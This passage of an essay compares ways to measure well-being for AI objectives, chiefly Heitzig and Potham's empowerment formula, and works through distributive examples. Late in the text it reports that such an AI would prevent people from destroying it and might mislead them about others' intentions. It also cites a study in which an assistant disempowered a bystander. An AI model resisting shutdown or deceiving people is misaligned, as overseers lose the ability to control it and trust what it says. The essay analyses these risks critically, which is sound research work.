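These results show that the measures disagree, but not which of them is right. Decancq and Neumann also had to estimate the German equivalent incomes indirectly. The survey hadn't asked people what they would give up for good health, so they inferred it from how satisfaction varied with income, health and employment. *Does going beyond income make a difference?*, which applies equivalent income to the European Union, also estimates people's preferences from their life satisfaction. If sick people have adapted and report being fairly content, poor health will seem to matter less than it does. If people have got used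 to their incomes, money will seem to matter less, so health will appear to be worth more money. These errors have opposite effects on the estimated value of health, and nobody knows which is larger.

The method also groups people by whether they are male, live with a partner and are between 45 and 60, and it assigns everyone in a group the same preferences. Decancq and Neumann see an advantage in this, because averaging removes personal quirks that perhaps shouldn't count. Averaging could help a sick woman who has adapted more than others in her group, since the calculation would assume that she minds her illness as much as they do. But she never said so, and the same kind of guess led language models to recommend lower salaries to women. If most of her group had adapted as she had, her score would reflect their resignation.

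## An AI objective that measures what people are able to do

Satisfaction ratings and equivalent incomes both depend on wants that may have adapted, and equal shares ignore what people can do with them. The capability approach, which Sen started and Nussbaum developed, instead compares people by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do or be, whether or not they choose it. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) uses the standard example of fasting. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the person fasting could eat. The approach also considers what people can do with what they own. A bicycle is useful for getting around in the Netherlands, which has bicycle paths, but not in a desert.

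By this standard, a widow at Singur was badly off if she could not have seen a doctor, even if she said her health was good. An AI using this standard would have to work out what people could do, which is harder to observe than what they say or own. Its designers would also have to decide which of the many things a person could do to measure.

### Counting the goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to avoid that last decision by counting nearly every possible goal. Their AI increases people's power to reach a wide range of goals, and never learns or guesses which of them people have. It needs only a model of how the world works and a model of what people would do if they had a particular goal.

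For each person and each possible goal, the AI first estimates C, the chance that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it. Delay lowers C. With a discount of 1% per step, a goal that someone would certainly reach in ten steps counts as 0.90. A goal they have already attained counts as 1, the maximum.

The AI then combines the chances into one person's power, I, which it measures in bits:

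I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …).

Someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power, and someone who can reach any of eight has 3 bits. Squaring the chances favours reliable options. The chances of four goals at 50% each add up to 2, the same as for two certain goals, but their squares add up to only 1, which gives 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that their axioms require an exponent above 1, not 2 specifically. They prefer 2 partly because complete control over a set of outcomes and complete subjection to chance are then equally far from zero.

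Finally, the AI combines everybody's power into a total, P:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I).

The sum runs over all the people, and the parameter ξ sets how strongly the total favours those with the least power. Heitzig and Potham allow any ξ above 0. The predecessor of this work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), uses ξ = 1. With that value, someone who can reach k goals for certain adds 1/k to the sum, and the total rises as the sum falls.

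| | First person's goals | Second person's goals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 8 | 0.68 |
| First person gains 2 | 4 | 8 | 1.42 |
| Second person gains 8 | 2 | 16 | 0.83 |

Each change doubles the number of goals one person can reach, but the first raises the total almost five times as much. Even if the second person could do anything, the total would only reach 1. But the AI would never hold the second person back just to narrow the gap, as strict equality could require, because any gain in anyone's power raises the total.

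The AI also considers the future, giving extra weight to periods when people have little power and to an action's worse possible outcomes. It usually picks the action with the best score, but not always, because Heitzig and Potham expect any such measure to miss something important about power.

How well the total protects a weak person depends on ξ and on how many other people there are. Suppose everyone can choose between two goals, and the AI could leave one person with only one goal to benefit others. Heitzig and Potham prove that no benefit to k other people can make up for this loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. When ξ is 1, this protects the person against one neighbour but not against two, because the total would rise despite the person's loss if two neighbours each went from two goals to five. Protecting someone against a million others would take a ξ of about 20. Heitzig and Potham concede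 that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it as a way to guarantee minimal individual rights.

Adding a person can also lower the formula's total, even if nobody loses anything. If a third person who can reach eight goals joins the two in the table, the total falls from 0.68 to 0.42. An AI that followed the formula literally would have a reason to discourage births. Heitzig and Potham say only that problems of population ethics are likely to arise when such a system operates on a very large scale.

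### Ana's resignation and Clara's claret

Suppose that the AI divides the common fund of 100 units, and that each unit puts one more goal within reach of whoever receives it. The total is highest when Ana, Ben and Clara get 33.3 units each. Ana wants 20 units and Clara wants 120, but the formula doesn't include what they want, so Ana's share stays the same however resigned she has become.

So far this matches an equal division of resources, but the two differ when people need different amounts to do the same things. If Ben has to spend 30 units on medicine before he can do anything else, the AI gives him 53 and the others 23 each, so all three can reach 23 goals. If Ben instead uses a wheelchair in a town without ramps, and needs two units for whatever the others can do with one, he gets 41 units and the others get 29 each. He can then reach only 21 goals, while each of the others can reach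 29. Raising ξ from 1 to 10 would give him 48 units and almost close the gap.

The formula also distinguishes the haemophiliac from the claret drinker. Suppose haemophilia cuts a man's chance of attaining each of 100 goals from 1 to 1/2. Treatment that restores those chances adds 2 bits to his power. A man who can already attain 100 goals but can't afford claret gains 0.014 bits when somebody buys him a bottle. The gain is the same however desperately he wants it, because the chance of attaining a goal can't exceed 1, and nobody has to find out whether he cultivated the taste on purpose.

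Paul's photography and a poor believer's pilgrimage would also be worth only 0.014 bits each. Cohen thought both might deserve help, but this AI couldn't distinguish either from a whim. Because it disregards how much people want things, it protects Ana from her low expectations but also ignores what matters most to each person.

The formula also doesn't always favour equal shares. It does when each extra unit of a resource adds no more power than the one before, but not when later units add much more. In an example from Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, two people share one unit of a resource, and each person's power in bits is the square of their share. An equal split gives each person a quarter of a bit, but the total is higher when one has a whole bit and the other has none. Such an unequal split may be sensible if two farmers have enough money for only one water pump, though the formula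 doesn't determine which farmer should have it.

### Who draws up the list of goals?

The AI doesn't need to know anybody's goals, but somebody has to give it a set of possible goals to count and decide how finely to divide them. Suppose a woman can reach 100 goals, one of which is to live with her child. If she loses the child, her power falls by 0.014 bits. Now suppose her life is the same, but the list contains 50 ways of life, each with and without the child. She can still reach 100 goals, but losing the child removes half of them and lowers her power by a full bit.

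The problem of expensive tastes can return in this way too. If a designer who loved wine listed 90 vintages beside ten other goals, giving someone a well-stocked cellar could raise their power by 3.3 bits, more than curing the haemophiliac would.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the measure, and that people could manipulate it. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, so that nobody has to write a separate list. The result then depends on how finely the AI's model divides the world into states, which they name as another possible source of error.

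Even a good list may contain many things that a particular person doesn't care about. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) distinguishes trivial benefits from meaningful ones, which improve someone's basic capabilities or help them with plans that matter to them. Its example of a benefit that is trivial for many users is a smart speaker that plays music without a phone. Other options are worse than trivial, and Ratti and Graves point out that being able to become a hitman is not part of a good life. Heitzig and Potham's AI has some protection against the hitman case, because a killer destroys the victim's power, but it has no protection against supplying endless trivial benefits.

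The AI could learn which goals people are likely to have and give those more weight. Heitzig and Potham consider this as a middle way between an AI that only empowers people and one that gives them what they want. But if the AI learned that Ana never seemed to want an education, it would give less weight to the goals that require one, and her resignation would again reduce her share.

### Resignation in the model of behaviour

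Resignation can also affect the measure through the AI's model of what people would do if they had a goal. Heitzig and Potham intend the model to be realistic about people's habits, mistakes and social norms. If custom would keep a widow from going to a clinic even when she wanted treatment, the clinic gives her little power, and a good model should reflect that.

Suppose a widow and a widower can each reach two goals for certain, and the AI can offer one of them a place at the clinic. The model predicts that the widower would get treatment 90% of the time if he wanted it, and the widow 10% of the time. With ξ at 1, giving him the place raises the total from 0 to 0.22, while giving it to her raises it to only 0.004. The AI gives him the place because it predicts that she is unlikely to come. At Singur, an AI that equalised satisfaction would also have treated the men, but because the women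 did not complain.

This AI can help the widow in a way the other AI could not. If a nurse who visited widows at home could raise her chance from 10% to 90%, sending the nurse would raise the total by as much as treating the widower. The formula therefore rewards the AI for removing the obstacle, provided its model represents the custom as an obstacle and not as a fact about what widows are like. The AI couldn't determine which it is from records of past visits.

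The model also affects how many options the AI offers. People who have to choose from a long menu make mistakes, and each mistake lowers the chance of attaining the goal. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of options is about

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1),

where β is again the reliability of the person's choices and ζ is the exponent on the chances, which is 2 here. Someone with a β of 3 would get about 19 options, and someone with a β of 1 would get two. Avoiding an overwhelming menu seems considerate. But a woman who has stopped caring which option she gets may look unreliable, and an AI that then offered her only two would give her even less reason to care.

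### Nussbaum's list and London and Heidari's life plans

Nussbaum avoids the problem of counting trivial goals by naming the capabilities that matter. Her ten are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. The minimum she sets for each isn't lowered by Ana's resignation or raised by Clara's taste for claret.

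Heitzig and Potham object that such lists are hard to compile, and that an AI would need a deep understanding of what the items mean. Dividing a fund also requires an exact minimum, and Ratti and Graves note that Nussbaum doesn't make clear where it lies. If Ana, Ben and Clara each needed 30 units to reach it, they all could, but the list wouldn't determine who should get the last 10. Nor would it determine who should go without if they each needed 40 and the fund were 20 units short. Heitzig and Potham's formula gives an answer at any level.

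London and Heidari judge an AI's actions by both a minimum for basic capabilities and each person's own plans. In their model, what people can do depends on their resources, their characteristics and their society. An older woman can read library books only if she has learned to read, can get to a library, and lives where no social norm keeps her out. An AI may act only if everyone who could live above the minimum on every basic capability at once still can afterward. It also must not worsen the best lives open to people, as judged by their own well-informed, considered values.

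If 10 units left Ana without enough food, London and Heidari would say that she has a right to more, regardless of what she wants. If 10 units took her above the minimum, the standard would be her own plans. London and Heidari treat people's values as fixed and leave changes in them to later work, so a plan that Ana had scaled down over many years would count in full. Clara's case is difficult for a different reason. Read strictly, the second condition forbids the AI to take units from Clara for Ana's sake if Clara's best life needs all of them. London and Heidari could answer that nobody has a right to a life plan that infringes on other people's basic entitlements. That would justify taking the units Ana needs to reach the minimum, but not any beyond it.

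London and Heidari's model is also less ready for use than its formulas make it look. They warn against turning it into a program that checks compliance automatically, and offer it as a shared vocabulary for people who work on AI and people who work on ethics.

### Does measuring capabilities leave the choice open?

Nussbaum's list can be criticized as paternalistic, because someone other than Ana decides what she should be able to do. The usual reply is that capabilities leave the choice to her. Ratti and Graves quote Nussbaum as saying that people may or may not use their freedoms, and "the choice is theirs". For example, a woman who can eat may still choose to fast. This reply passes the earlier test for paternalism, since Ana can say no. It is less convincing about what she might have had instead, because if the fund buys everyone a place at a clinic, Ana can decline to go but can't have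 the money.

London and Heidari also insist that people may choose to live below the minimum, for instance by working very long hours at a job they love, as long as they could do otherwise. They allow an AI to override a competent adult only under four conditions. It must know what the person would choose if well informed, the person must be unaware of a fact that would change their choice, there must be no way to tell them, and the means must be proportionate. In their example, someone deep in conversation boards the wrong train, and a friend pulls them off. An AI that can talk to Ana every day will rarely meet the third condition, because it can tell her what she doesn't know. Their account therefore almost never lets the AI override her, but it also offers little help if she hears all the facts and still wants 20 units.

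Heitzig and Potham's AI tries to keep people powerful whether or not they wish to be, although it seems the least paternalistic of the three because it has no view about how anyone should live. The 2025 paper considers a pill that would put someone into a permanent coma. If the person can otherwise reach about 100 goals, and the AI gives the future almost as much weight as the present, it hands over the pill only if the chance that they take it at each step is below about one in a million. Most people would approve of that, but they may not approve of how the AI protects itself. It will usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because they would permanently lose the power that its help gives them. Ana can leave her 33 units unused, for example, but may not be able to get rid of the AI that provides them. The AI might even mislead people about what others are going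 to do, if false beliefs would help them to cooperate.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest using their measure as a limit instead of a goal. The AI would do what its user asked, as long as people's total power did not decline in the long run. This would leave more decisions to people, but if Ana starts with 10 units and asks for no more, an AI that only has to prevent a decline can leave her with 10.

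### Tests with simulated people and programmers

The 2026 paper is purely theoretical. For the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, so it counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. Its only reward for these steps came from the increase in the person's power.

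This experiment shows that an AI can be useful without knowing what someone wants, at least in a tiny world where nearly everything worth doing lies behind one door. It included only one person, so it couldn't test the part of the formula that divides power between people.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) shows why that part matters by adding a bystander. In the study, a simulated assistant moved boxes around a grid to increase one user's power. The paper measures power differently, by how much a person's actions determine what happens next. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained assistant reduced the bystander's power in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the conditions. A more capable assistant didn't always do more damage, and the rate varied greatly with the objective. An assistant that worked only for Clara might leave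 Ana with less power in the same way, without intending to harm her.

Researchers have tried one kind of empowerment with real people. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. But each programmer worked alone with the assistant, so it did not have to divide anything between people.

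Heitzig and Potham call for tests with real people in both of their papers, but neither paper includes one. Researchers could start by testing the AI's model of behaviour. They could use it to predict how often people with low and high expectations would attain a set of goals, then give everyone the same resources, pay them to pursue goals drawn at random from the set, and count how many they attained. If people with low expectations after long deprivation did better than predicted, the model would be wrongly treating their resignation as a lack of ability.
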